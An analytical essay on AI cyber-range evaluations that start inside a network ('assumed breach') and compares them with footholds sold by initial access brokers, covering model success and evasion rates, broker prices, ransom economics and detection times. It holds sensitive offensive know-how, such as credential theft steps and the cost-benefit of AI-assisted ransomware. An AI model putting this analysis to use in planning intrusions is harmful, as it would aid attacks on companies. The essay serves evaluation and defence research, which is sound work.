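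The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. In practice, the attack's success would have depended on how quickly someone acted on those warnings. AISI was looking for weaknesses and did not have a team of defenders try to remove the agent.

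This starting position, like the employee's laptop in TrustedSec's tests, could represent a dishonest employee as well as a thief. Both might type the same commands, but only the employee already knows where the valuable data is and which colleague to ask for help.

### An older test in a Windows domain

Before either of AISI's ranges, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito tested an AI in an assumed breach, the term they used for their design in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025). They placed an AI-driven attacker inside Game of Active Directory, a practice network of deliberately vulnerable Windows domains. The attacker's task was to compromise accounts, and it compromised some.

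The tested models are long out of date, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. The test network, Game of Active Directory, is still useful because it is freely available. Other researchers can set up the same domains and repeat the test with a newer model or a different starting account. Changing only the account would show how much of a result is due to the AI and how much to the access the testers gave it.

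### Irregular's challenges

Developers also hire or invite outside firms to test their models. One such firm, Irregular, worked with OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged a 100% success rate on network attack simulation and 52% on evasion.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network tasks from Irregular's Atomic Challenges, which each have a narrow scope, so the score doesn't show that the model can break into any network. It averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of longer attacks with several stages. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% on the network tasks, so they were barely useful for telling strong models apart.

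Evasion is the odd one out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% there, practically the same as its successor, although GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's 27% on the long scenarios. The new model solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. Since it never failed in the other two categories, both of the challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks. This makes the missing defenders in AISI's ranges more troubling. The ranges leave out the part of an intrusion in which, by Irregular's measure, the newest models have improved least. (They could also be well short of a ceiling there, and 52% is hardly reassuring if an attacker has many footholds to try.)

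In that article, Irregular does not say where the attacker starts in any of its sets of tests. Its network attack tasks might begin with an administrator's password or with only an address, and the 100% would mean very different things in the two cases. The design of the long scenarios must include some of this information, because Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes attack trees, branching diagrams of possible attacks, which record the conditions that must hold before each step. But an average over ten scenarios does not show which of those conditions the testers met for the model.

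Irregular's third set of tests, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices, and the attacker's starting conditions vary. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker run commands on the server, but only if they could already reach it over a network. Another was in a browser, but the testers had turned off its sandbox, a barrier that contains malicious code. A third let a phone app alter text messages, but only if the app already had permission to read them.

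### The tests in developers' system cards

AI companies publish a system card with most major releases, describing the model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results from five hacking tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym) and includes AISI's results from cyber ranges. According to onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*, AISI ran an early version of the model on three ranges, including The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens for each attempt.

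Most of the five tests concern software flaws, so the idea of a foothold in a company barely applies to them. In ExploitBench, for example, the model receives a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. It starts with almost nothing but information, and has no employee's account or network to move through.

Kimi K3's results show that an exploit-writing test may reveal little about how well a model can carry out an intrusion. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never gained full control over what the program runs, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. Yet it once completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones. Attacking a weakly defended network from inside evidently doesn't require the ability to write first-rate browser exploits. A model could presumably also be excellent at finding flaws but unable to navigate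 a network of twenty machines.

In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI puts the model in its highest risk category for hacking. Thesis9 reports that one criterion for that category is the ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its Zero Energy results to support the rating, but those attacks effectively began with a foothold. AISI and CAISI also use "end-to-end" for attacks in The Last Ones, where the attacker starts with network access. Attacks described this way start inside the victim's network, and someone else may have had to get the attacker there.

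## How footholds on sale compare with the starting points of AI tests

A broker's customer often starts with more access than an AI does in a test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models in Zero Energy began on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no domain credentials. Happe and Cito gave their AI full control of a similar machine inside the practice network. They also gave it a range of addresses to attack and a list of likely usernames, but no passwords.

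Buyers usually get a working account too. In Rapid7's study, three quarters of the offers that stated a privilege level included a domain account, either an ordinary user's or an administrator's. On the RAMP forum the share was about 90%, though two sellers posted most of the threads there. Both tests therefore start with less access than the typical listing that states a privilege level. They may not start with less access than listings that don't state one, because some of those probably offered a firewall or VPN gateway, which might give the buyer little more than a position at the edge of the network.

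Some tests give the attacker more access at the start than an ordinary VPN login provides. In the exercise on its own cloud platform, AISI assumed an attacker with a researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine.

Getting a first account can take work. In one of Happe and Cito's runs, the AI found an account whose settings let anyone request data encrypted with its password. Two password-cracking programs rejected the data because of its format. The AI fetched the data again, recovered the password and confirmed that it worked, all within ten rounds of planning. The buyer of a domain user account pays to skip this work. The step was easier than it would be at many companies, because the practice network has deliberately weak settings and the password was in a widely used list. An attacker without an account might get no further at a company with better security.

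A buyer of high-end access may start with the control that an AI test requires a model to gain. The models in Zero Energy had to recover the scrambled password of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. Someone who bought a domain administrator account for that domain would already control it. But the simulated company has three separate forests (groups of domains with a common directory), for corporate systems, management and research, and an administrator's powers normally don't extend beyond their own forest. The buyer of an administrator account in the corporate forest would still have to find a way into the research forest, and might not learn from the listing that it existed.

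### An employee's login and a hacker's own machine

These testers give the AI complete control of a machine that is already on the victim's network and full of hacking tools. Few criminals begin with such a machine. It doesn't run the company's security software, and no employee uses it. Happe and Cito also raised the limit on simultaneous connections to 100 so that the AI could run many commands at once.

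Of the footholds on sale, a VPN login is the closest to the starting point of AI tests. The buyer can use any tools and AI models, but how much of the network they can reach depends on the company. Some companies admit any device with the right password, while others check that the device is one of theirs or let VPN users reach only a few servers.

The models in Zero Energy gained similar access. According to Zorz, an error in the range's router let them make their connections look internal, so they could reach the domain controllers and protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. A permissive VPN setup would give a buyer much the same reach, usually with an account as well.

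Remote desktop access, the type brokers advertise most, is less like the tests because the buyer works on a machine the company controls. An ordinary user usually can't install software, and endpoint protection (software that watches a machine for malicious activity) inspects what the user runs. Administrators can set idle sessions to disconnect. The desktop editions of Windows normally allow only one active user at a time, so a buyer who connects during the day may disconnect the employee. An RDWeb portal can be even more limited, opening only a single application.

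These rules affect the tools attackers rely on. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security firm Sophos, covers 661 of the firm's investigations into attacks on companies, from the year to October 2025. The tools attackers used most came from Impacket, a kit for working with Windows networks. Impacket needs the programming language Python, so Sophos advises companies to block Python on machines whose users don't need it. That would hamper a buyer on an employee's desktop, but not an AI with its own Kali machine.

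An AI may also struggle to use a desktop. Happe and Cito removed the graphical interface from their attacking machine because their software could only send typed commands, so their AI could not have used the market's most common product as sold. Newer models can operate a desktop from screenshots. A buyer can also set up a tunnel, a program on the victim's machine that relays traffic from the attacker's computer. The AI can then work from a command line much as it does in the tests, though endpoint protection may detect the tunnel.

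The buyer gets a machine that belongs on the network, so nobody will wonder why it is there, whereas an unfamiliar Kali machine would stand out to anyone who looked. The buyer's machine may also hold an employee's files and saved logins.

If the company requires a second proof of identity, the buyer has to get past that too. Sophos found this protection missing or incomplete in 59% of its cases. Attackers had already made some progress at those companies, so the share among companies in general is probably lower. But brokers sell access to the same kind of company, because a login that works without a second proof is easier to sell.

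Even a company that requires a second proof of identity may not ask for it often. In one of Sophos's cases, attackers tricked employees into approving a login and stole the resulting session tokens. Nearly a week later, they got in again without a new prompt. In Microsoft's system, such tokens last 90 days by default.

Logging in can also expose the buyer. Rapid7 advises companies to treat logins from unfamiliar places or outside business hours as early signs of a break-in. The AI on a tester's machine doesn't face this risk because it doesn't have to log in as an employee to reach its starting position.

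### Expired, resold and misdescribed access

Bought access can stop working at any moment if an employee changes the password or the company patches the flaw, while a tester's machine normally keeps working until the test is over. Only brokers and their customers know how often this happens to access that has been sold.

For a buyer who doesn't care which company they attack, dead access is mainly an expense. Suppose an AI takes over the network in six of ten attempts, and one foothold in three is dead on arrival. The AI then succeeds on four purchases in ten. If each purchase costs $500, a working foothold costs $750 on average, which is hardly prohibitive. (Both proportions are invented.)

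Some access changes hands too quickly to go stale. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In cases where one group broke in and another took over, the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Increasingly, the first group installs its partner's malware or tunnel during the initial infection. The partner then starts with a connection of its own choosing, which resembles a tester's prepared machine more than a stolen password does.

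According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, one group passed access to another in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. Most of these hand-offs were probably not forum sales, because Mandiant sees the groups increasingly working together directly instead of trading on underground markets.

The 22-second median may also miss sales of stolen passwords, which leave no trace on the victim's network. In the PacketWatch case, months passed between the theft and the attack.

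A broker can sell the same access twice, and a buyer can sell it on. Two intruders are more likely to attract attention than one, and whoever launches ransomware first may ruin the network for the other. But used access isn't always worse, because a buyer might find accounts and tools that an earlier intruder left behind. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American think tank RAND, describes a similar case in which an AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made on the same target.

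Listings can misstate the victim's revenue, which affects the ransom, or the privilege level, which affects how much work remains for the attacker. "Admin" can mean control of one machine, one domain among several, or a website's settings. Rapid7 found that "admin panel" access was the most common type on offer for government victims, and much of it probably doesn't involve administering a Windows domain.

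The AI in a test can usually rely on what the testers tell it. Happe and Cito told their AI which addresses to attack, which to leave alone and which of two similar tools was more stable. Zero Energy resembles a purchased foothold more than The Last Ones does, because it has no guaranteed route to the goal. The models tested on it could still assume that the goal existed, whereas a buyer has to find out whether the network contains anything worth stealing.

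### How quickly defenders notice

Nobody was watching for intruders in The Last Ones or Zero Energy. In Sophos's cases, the median time from the start of an attack to its discovery was three days. It was two days for customers whose networks Sophos already monitored and five for those that used its incident-response service. Attackers targeted Active Directory a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. When they stole data, they typically did so about 79 hours into the attack, less than two hours before someone detected it.

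Kutscher gives a much longer median of 14 days, but Mandiant handles many cases of espionage and of North Koreans working in IT jobs at the victim company, and the median for each of those groups was 122 days. Sophos's figures are a better guide to what a typical broker's customer faces, because 84% of its cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

By those figures, the AI has time to spare, since even the slower of the two models that solved Zero Energy typically needed less than two days. But human intruders may do very little for days, as in the Lynx case, and so set off few alarms. An AI that does the same work in one night could attract attention much sooner. Sophos suspects that human attackers who hurry already make more noise than they intend.

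The figures for discovery also include attacks that defenders noticed too late, for example after finding encrypted files and a ransom note. Kutscher reports that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% a year earlier. In the other cases, they heard from someone else, such as the police, a security firm or the attackers.

Endpoint protection is common but patchy. Sophos found unprotected machines in 29% of its cases. The share of all machines without protection could be much smaller, but an intruder may need only one to work from. Attackers also time their attacks, launching 88% of the ransomware in Sophos's data outside business hours, when a warning may go unread until morning.

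### Three buyers in one company

In a hypothetical example, a simulated company has 150 employees and one Windows domain. It has a file server, a backup server and endpoint protection on nearly every machine, and an outside firm checks the alerts on weekdays. Three criminals each buy genuine access to it. The first gets a VPN login with a domain user account, the second gets a remote desktop with local administrator rights, and the third gets a domain administrator account.

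Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the objective, which is typically control of the domain. All three buyers start with initial access already done. The table lists most of the remaining work, along with the extortion that follows domain control. It also compares the buyers with an AI that starts on a tester's machine without an account.

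| Work remaining | VPN, domain user | Remote desktop, local administrator | Domain administrator | AI without an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the network | Most of it | Most of it | Mainly data and backups | Most of it |
| Keeping the access | Yes | Yes | Yes, but easily done | Little or none |
| Getting a domain account | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Gaining higher privileges | On machines and in the domain | In the domain | No | On machines and in the domain |
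| Moving between machines | Yes | Yes | Mostly by logging in | Yes |
| Theft and ransomware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data theft at most, in many tests |

The buyer with the VPN login starts in a position closest to that of the AI in Zero Energy, but has an account. The buyer's tools run on their own computer, where the company's endpoint protection can't detect them, although it may detect what the tools do to other machines. The buyer doesn't yet control a company machine and must find a weakness that gives them one. The password could also change, so they will want a second way in before trying anything likely to attract attention.

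The work left for the buyer with remote desktop access depends on the machine. If it's a server where a domain administrator logged in that morning, the buyer might find the password in memory and finish the hardest part of the takeover in minutes. A receptionist's computer may hold nothing useful, and the local account may have no rights in the domain. The buyer could then be worse off than the one with the VPN login, despite probably having paid more.

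Zorz reports that AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, in Zero Energy because the feature did not work well with the range's virtual machines. Credential Guard would have made passwords harder to find, so this part of the range was easier than it would be at a company that uses the feature.

The buyer with the domain administrator account already has the control that comes last on Booz Allen's list. They can create spare accounts in case the company resets the one they bought, then steal files, delete the backups and launch the ransomware, much as the Lynx intruder did. An AI could still help, for example by sorting through a file server, but a test of stealing credentials and gaining privileges mostly measures skills this buyer doesn't need.

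### Harder or easier than a purchase

Tests are harder than what most buyers face, mainly because the models start without an account. The models in Zero Energy also worked offline, against defences that many small companies lack, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. There were no careless employees or forgotten old servers to exploit. Sophos found that 13% of the Windows servers whose version it could identify were no longer supported by Microsoft.

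The ready-made attacking machine makes tests easier, as does access that won't disappear halfway through. AISI's choice of security updates from before September 2026 may have made Zero Energy a little easier as well. The lack of people watching probably matters most, and it matters more to some buyers than to others. Suppose each step of an attack carries a 5% chance that someone notices and throws the intruder out, independently of the other steps. An intruder who needs 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, would get through them all about 19% of the time. One who needs only five would succeed about 77% of the time. (The 5% is invented, and real steps vary a great deal in how much noise they make.)

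A test without defenders therefore overstates the AI's chances most for an attacker who still has a long way to go, such as the buyer of an ordinary employee's login. Making the AI start without an account has the opposite effect, but getting a first account is only one part of a long takeover, and defenders can interrupt any part. For the buyer of a domain administrator account, the test is harder than the real job, and its result is a poor guide to how much AI would help.

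## The argument that starting inside the network is realistic

Testers who start an AI inside a network can say that real criminals start there too, because they buy their way in. AISI's warning about attackers who "provide network access to models" relies on something like this. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A foothold costs little compared with what an attacker can earn from it.
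2. The attackers of most concern do buy footholds.
3. What they buy resembles what the test gives the AI.
4. The scarce skill in an attack is takeover, not entry.

If all four premises are true, much of the effort in a test that starts outside the network would go toward gaining access that attackers can buy for a few hundred dollars. The premises hold for some attackers, but for fewer than the phrase "real criminals" suggests.

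### The price of a foothold, a run and a ransom

Darkweb IQ put the average price of access at $439 in early 2026. By AISI's estimates, the same amount would pay for five 100-million-token runs on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (about $85 each), nine on GLM-5.2, or nearly 370 on DeepSeek's much weaker V4-Pro. A run on any of these models now costs less than access, though AISI used the developers' advertised prices and an attacker's real costs may differ.

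Both cost little compared with a ransom. In 2025, 28% of victims paid and the median payment was $59,565, according to Chainalysis figures in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Firms that negotiate for victims see larger sums. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a median of $150,000 for the second quarter of 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports an average of $321,000 for the third quarter, but only about six of the security firm GuidePoint's 29 clients paid, and its cases tend to be severe.

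Even the lowest of these figures leaves the attacker a wide margin. A foothold and one run on Opus cost $524 in total. A 28% chance of receiving $59,565 is worth about $16,700, or $15,000 if the ransomware group takes a tenth, as the now-defunct RansomHub did. The attacker would break even if one purchase in 29 led to a successful takeover. The best models succeed far more often than that in The Last Ones, though nobody tries to stop them in that test.

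This estimate is rough. Companies whose networks can be entered with a $439 foothold are probably smaller than those that pay a typical ransom, and the estimate leaves out the attacker's time and the cost of laundering the money. Attackers can also face an entry fee. According to Kutscher, RansomHub asked affiliates for a $5,000 deposit, more than eleven times the price of the foothold.

A more serious objection is that the advertised price may be only a small part of what the attacker pays. Volkov, the broker sentenced in March 2026, charged $1,000 up front and generally took 15 to 20% of any ransom, according to Cyber Daily's *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (2025). He received about $94,000 and $162,000 from two ransoms that totalled $1.55 million. Kutscher reports that groups looking for access typically offer 20 to 50% of the profits. On those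 terms, access may be the attacker's largest expense.

But the attacker owes the share only if the victim pays, so even someone with hardly any cash can afford access. They do need a good enough reputation for a broker to trust them to hand over the money.

It is hard to tell how common these deals are. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransoms in 2025 and $14 million in payments to brokers, less than 2% of the ransom total. If brokers had taken 15 to 20% of every ransom, they would have received $123 million to $164 million. Either most of the ransom money came from attacks without such a deal, or the tracing misses much of what brokers earn.

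The cheapest access may also be a bad bargain. The Record quotes Darkweb IQ on an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory", which presumably means logins that are hard to do much with. If a domain administrator account costs $8,000, more than half of the purchases have to succeed by the same calculation. A buyer who already controls the domain could reasonably hope for that, and a seller is likely to ask that much only for access to a company that could pay a larger ransom.

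### Which attackers buy access

Court cases prove that brokers find customers, but only one of three recent American cases, Volkov's, shows much about who those customers are. They included the Yanluowang group, and ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* reports ransom demands of between $300,000 and $15 million. Two of at least eight confirmed victims paid.

The other two cases are mainly evidence about sellers. The Justice Department's *Jordanian Man Admits Selling Unauthorized Access to Computer Networks of 50 Companies* (2026) concerns Feras Albashiti, who sold an undercover officer access to at least 50 companies on a single day in May 2023. The department's *Romanian National Sentenced for Selling Access to Networks* (2026) concerns Catalin Dragomir, who broke into a computer at an Oregon state government office in June 2021 and sold the access after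 showing the buyer samples of the personal data on it. The department says he also sold access to many other American networks and puts the losses at $250,000 or more, but it doesn't describe what the buyers did. The sales in all three cases took place between 2021 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about the trade today.

Investigations of recent attacks are more informative. In the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers most often got into the victim's network through a foothold that another group had already established. This accounted for 30% of cases, up from 15% in 2024, compared with 27% for exploited software flaws and 20% for password guessing. Another 10% began with stolen passwords, a category that in Mandiant's data includes logins obtained from criminal forums.

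These percentages would fit a sample of just 30 cases, nine of which involved an earlier intruder, so a few cases could explain much of the apparent doubling. Still, the share is far higher than the 10% across all Mandiant investigations. Buying access, or getting it from a partner, seems to be much more common in ransomware than in other intrusions.

Payment records also point to a connection. According to BeInCrypto, Chainalysis found that surges in brokers' income tend to come about 30 days before increases in ransom payments and in the number of victims named on leak sites. This timing would fit affiliates buying access and using it within weeks, but a newly discovered flaw in a popular product could produce the same pattern by giving brokers and ransomware groups more victims at once.

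Attackers buy access in several ways. Traditionally, a broker breaks into a network, advertises the access and waits for a customer. In other cases, the customer advertises first, asking for access to companies in certain countries or above a certain revenue. Some groups have a standing partnership with a supplier. UNC2165, Mandiant's name for a group that overlaps with the sanctioned Russian gang Evil Corp, gets almost all its access from one supplier, UNC1543.

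In a 2025 joint attack by UNC1543 and UNC2165, an employee visited a compromised website, which infected the machine with UNC1543's malware. About 70 minutes later, the malware installed UNC2165's tunnel into the network. UNC2165 started exploring the network 45 minutes later. It stole passwords and terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and launched ransomware. An AI working for UNC2165 would have started with a working connection to one employee's machine, which is fairly close to an assumed breach.

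Many ransomware attackers don't need a supplier, though. Akira and Qilin named more victims on their leak sites in 2025 than any other ransomware brands, and Kutscher describes affiliates of both who break in themselves. One Akira affiliate group exploits known flaws in devices at the edge of victims' networks, and a Qilin affiliate group logs in to VPNs with stolen or guessed passwords.

Attackers who break in themselves end up in the same position as those who buy access, and the rest of the attack is the same, so a test that starts inside the network is relevant to both. But the part of the argument that depends on buying access covers only buyers. A buyer pays a known price for entry, whereas an attacker who breaks in alone succeeds only some of the time, and AI might change how often.

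### One company, two intrusions

The access that tests start with is reasonably similar to an ordinary VPN login bought from a broker, but less similar to purchased control of a domain. Even with similar footholds, two attackers can get very different results, as happened at one company in Mandiant's caseload.

A user there downloaded a malicious copy of a popular program for connecting to remote machines. The supplier behind it, UNC6016, passed the access to a ransomware group, which moved through the network, stole customer data and encrypted the company's systems. While Mandiant was helping with the recovery, someone at the company downloaded another malicious program. UNC6016 got back in and gave the access to a second group. That group also moved between machines and created new accounts, but the defenders removed it within two hours.

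The supplier, the company and the method of entry were the same both times. The main difference was that the security team was on high alert the second time. Two hours would also have been too short for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, where its fastest run took five hours. A test that leaves out the people who might respond can copy a buyer's foothold accurately and still give a poor estimate of the buyer's chances.

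### Whether takeover is the scarce skill

The way criminals divide the money suggests that they value the later part of an attack more than the entry. Volkov usually got no more than a fifth of a ransom, and even the most generous offers Kutscher reports leave half of the profits to the group that continues the attack. That group's share also covers the negotiation, the ransomware and the risk of arrest, as well as the work of taking over the network. Still, brokers would presumably demand more if entry were the hard part.

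Takeover is also a large job, which takes a human expert about 20 hours in The Last Ones. Attackers moved between machines in 76% of Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026, so most needed at least some of the skills that the ranges test.

Some of the most profitable attacks need very little of this work. Members of the Silent Ransom group, which targets law firms, phone employees while pretending to be IT support, and have even walked into offices in that role to copy files from the firms' machines. The group's ransoms were a major reason Coveware's average payment rose to $1.88 million while the median fell. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior partners that their laptops are "the entire attack chain" and forecasts that the campaign will affect most of the Am Law 100, a ranking of large American law firms.

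An AI that completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones would add little to such an attack, because the test does not include the difficult part, which is persuading a lawyer to trust a stranger on the phone.

The same is true of some thefts from a single application. In 2025, attackers using the name CL0P exploited a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance and other operations, and stole documents from many of those companies. Getting into the application mattered more to them than moving across each company's network.

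However, data theft alone makes money less reliably. Only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced data theft without encryption paid in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) predicted that attackers might return to encrypting files, which is more likely to make victims pay. Encrypting a whole company's files requires wide control of its network, so takeover would then matter more. The law-firm ransoms came after that prediction and show that theft can still pay very well if the data is embarrassing enough.

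AI may weaken the premise. If takeover used to be scarce because few people could do it, it is becoming less scarce now that a model can complete a difficult cyber range for less than the price of the login. Against weakly defended networks, getting a foothold could become harder than taking over the network. A test that starts inside would then show that takeover is no longer much of an obstacle, but it would be a poor way to find out what still limits attackers.

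### Practical reasons to start inside

Testers have good reasons to start inside that don't depend on what criminals do. A common starting position makes models comparable. AISI could plot GLM-5.2's progress through The Last Ones against that of older models because they all started from the same point in the same network. The comparison would have meant little if one model had started with a better account than another. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and overall got about as far as Opus 4.5.

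Starting inside also focuses the test on one stage, the takeover. If a model got in on one attempt in ten, testers would need about a hundred attempts to watch it try ten takeovers. The test still doesn't isolate a single ability, because a takeover requires several. AISI points out that a stalled model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be unable to keep a long plan going.

The third reason is that realistic entry often involves people who haven't agreed to take part. Phishing and other forms of deception were the most common way in among Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, and voice phishing came second in Mandiant's for 2025. Testing these methods properly would mean having an AI deceive real employees, or at least volunteers who don't know when the call will come. Attacking real companies' internet-facing systems without permission is also illegal in most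 places. Testers can build an imitation of a company's outer defences, but its employees are harder to imitate convincingly.

These reasons justify the design as a way to measure takeover. They don't depend on whether criminals buy access, so they aren't evidence that the starting position is realistic.

### Attackers who take what is for sale

If all four premises are true, the test represents an attacker who can pay for access, or has a partner who will supply it, and who accepts whichever victims are available. Some buyers specify a country or a minimum revenue, and some refuse healthcare, government or critical infrastructure because attacks there may bring too much attention. But they will accept any company that meets their criteria.

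Other attackers need one particular victim. A spy who wants a certain ministry's files, for example, gains nothing from cheap access to an unrelated company. Of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, 41% were after money, 16% were engaged in espionage, and another 37% had unknown motives.

The same test result therefore implies different odds for different attackers. Suppose an AI takes over three networks in ten, the success rate of the first Mythos Preview in The Last Ones. Someone who buys footholds in five different companies for about $2,200 in total has an 83% chance of taking over at least one, if the attempts are independent and the real networks are no harder than the range. An attacker who needs one particular company has at most a 30% chance, and only if they can get into that company's network to begin with.

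## The argument that starting inside hides help to attackers who cannot buy access

An assumed-breach test starts with the testers already inside, so it would not detect whether AI helped an attacker get in. The objection covers two groups who may never get inside on their own. Some people cannot buy access at all, because they lack money, contacts or a reputation, or because they fear fraud and the police. Others could buy access to plenty of companies, but not to the one they want to attack.

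### People who cannot buy

Even attackers with small budgets could afford basic access. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an amateur spends up to $1,000 on an attack and a group of one to three criminals about $10,000. At the early-2026 average price of $439, the amateur could buy two basic footholds. A domain administrator account, at about $8,000, would exceed the amateur's budget and take most of the small group's.

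Contacts are harder to come by. Rapid7 describes RAMP as invite-only and reports that Exploit tightened its vetting after police closed rival forums. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* gives an idea of what vetting involves. For that 2017 study, researchers joined a closed Russian market that sold ways of exploiting software flaws. They spent about six months building a credible profile and a reputation among hackers, and needed some Russian. The administrators also checked applicants' backgrounds. AI could now write the Russian, but a newcomer would still need a history that other members recognise. (An AI that could build up such a history would be giving real help with access, and no test of takeover would measure it.)

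Closed markets tend to have the better goods. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) found that the median price of hacking tools was $100 on ordinary forums and $2,000 on a Russian market that admitted only people active in related communities. The study attributes the difference to the more mature products that vetted members discuss. Access to companies may follow the same pattern. Pogorelec reports that expensive access is now sold through relationships that ZeroFox expects to stay private.

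A newcomer also risks paying for nothing. The forum Exploit has its own escrow service, called the guarantor, which is meant to prevent this. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of the forum's trade in software that disguises malware, found that moderators encourage and sometimes enforce the use of the guarantor. Moderators also close listings and demand deposits of $1,000 to $1,800 before trading can resume. These measures protect buyers, including inexperienced ones, but only on forums that enforce them. Even then, escrow can show only that a login works on the day of the sale.

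Buyers also have reason to fear the police. The broker Albashiti sold access to an undercover officer, and an officer could just as well pose as a seller. The police who closed RaidForums, a large market for stolen data, had worked out which of its users were buyers, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Europol sprengt eines der größten Hackerforen der Welt*.

A determined newcomer can still reach some sellers. DarkForums has fairly open registration, and some of the access sold there is cheap. But the newcomer mostly lacks a reliable way to get good access, such as control of a domain, or a deal in which the broker waits for a share of the ransom.

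### Victims who are not for sale

Even a rich and well-connected attacker may find that nobody is selling access to the company they want. Brokers target victims en masse, according to Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025), so their stock depends on which companies left a way in, and only loosely on what customers want.

At the rate ZeroFox counted in early 2026, brokers post 370 public listings a quarter, or 1,480 a year. If each listing offers access to one company, equally likely to be any of 300,000 firms, a particular firm has about a 0.5% chance of being listed in a given year, and an attacker waiting for it would wait about 200 years on average. An attacker who would accept any of 200 firms would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them listed within a year.

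The 300,000 is an assumption, and public listings are only part of the market. Darkweb IQ's count of private offers in late 2025 came to about 8,800 a year. At that rate, the named firm's chance would be about 3%, while the attacker with 200 acceptable victims would almost certainly find one. The two attackers' chances would therefore still differ greatly even if the estimate of the market's size were far off.

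Listings are also unevenly distributed. In Rapid7's study, 30.9% were for networks in the United States and 14.2% were for government bodies. A spy targeting an American agency therefore has better than average odds of finding access for sale. But much of the government access on sale was only to an "admin panel", and the spy would usually have to recognise the agency from a listing that didn't name it.

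An attacker who cannot buy access to the named firm may be able to get in through one of its suppliers. Pogorelec recounts that between August 2025 and June 2026, attackers using the ShinyHunters name stole access tokens from three software companies and used them to reach customers' data in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. If the named firm has 20 suppliers that could let an attacker in, the chance that at least one of the 21 companies appears in the public listings rises to about 10% a year. But access through a supplier may reach only one application, and the attacker still has to find out who the suppliers are.

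An attacker could also ask a broker to break into the named company, but that reveals the plan to a stranger who might sell the information. The broker may also fail, since being good at finding easy targets doesn't necessarily make someone good at breaking into a particular harder one.

Some attackers need several specific victims. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. The report finds no single technical bottleneck and concludes that the main constraint is probably the attackers' operational capacity, which buying one login at one power company would hardly change.

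State agencies often don't need a broker, though. In both attacks on power companies that Murray and colleagues model, a highly capable organisation gets in through a VPN flaw that nobody else knows about. Such attackers may have a good chance of getting in even though they cannot buy access to their target. The objection is stronger for attackers who have a fixed target and only modest skills, such as an activist group or someone with a grudge against a former employer.

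### Entry multiplied by takeover

Written as a formula, an attacker's chance of success is:

P(success) = P(entry) × P(takeover | entry)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises every attacker's chance of takeover once inside from 0.1 to 0.6. Attackers who buy access have a chance of entry of 1 with or without AI. Those who cannot buy access have to break in, and AI raises their chance of entry from 0.02 to 0.3.

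| | Entry | Takeover once inside | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer without AI | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Buyer with AI | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Excluded attacker without AI | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Excluded attacker with AI | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

AI makes an attacker who buys access six times as likely to succeed, because it makes takeover six times as likely. An attacker who cannot buy access must also break in, which AI makes fifteen times as likely, so this attacker becomes ninety times as likely to succeed overall. An assumed-breach test would measure only the sixfold improvement in takeover, so it would greatly understate the relative uplift for attackers who cannot buy access.

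The same test would overstate how often that attacker succeeds, giving a rate of 60% when the true rate is 18%. It would also overstate the attacker's gain, giving 50 percentage points when the true gain is just under 18. Critics who say assumed breach hides risk and critics who say it exaggerates risk can therefore both be right about the same attacker.

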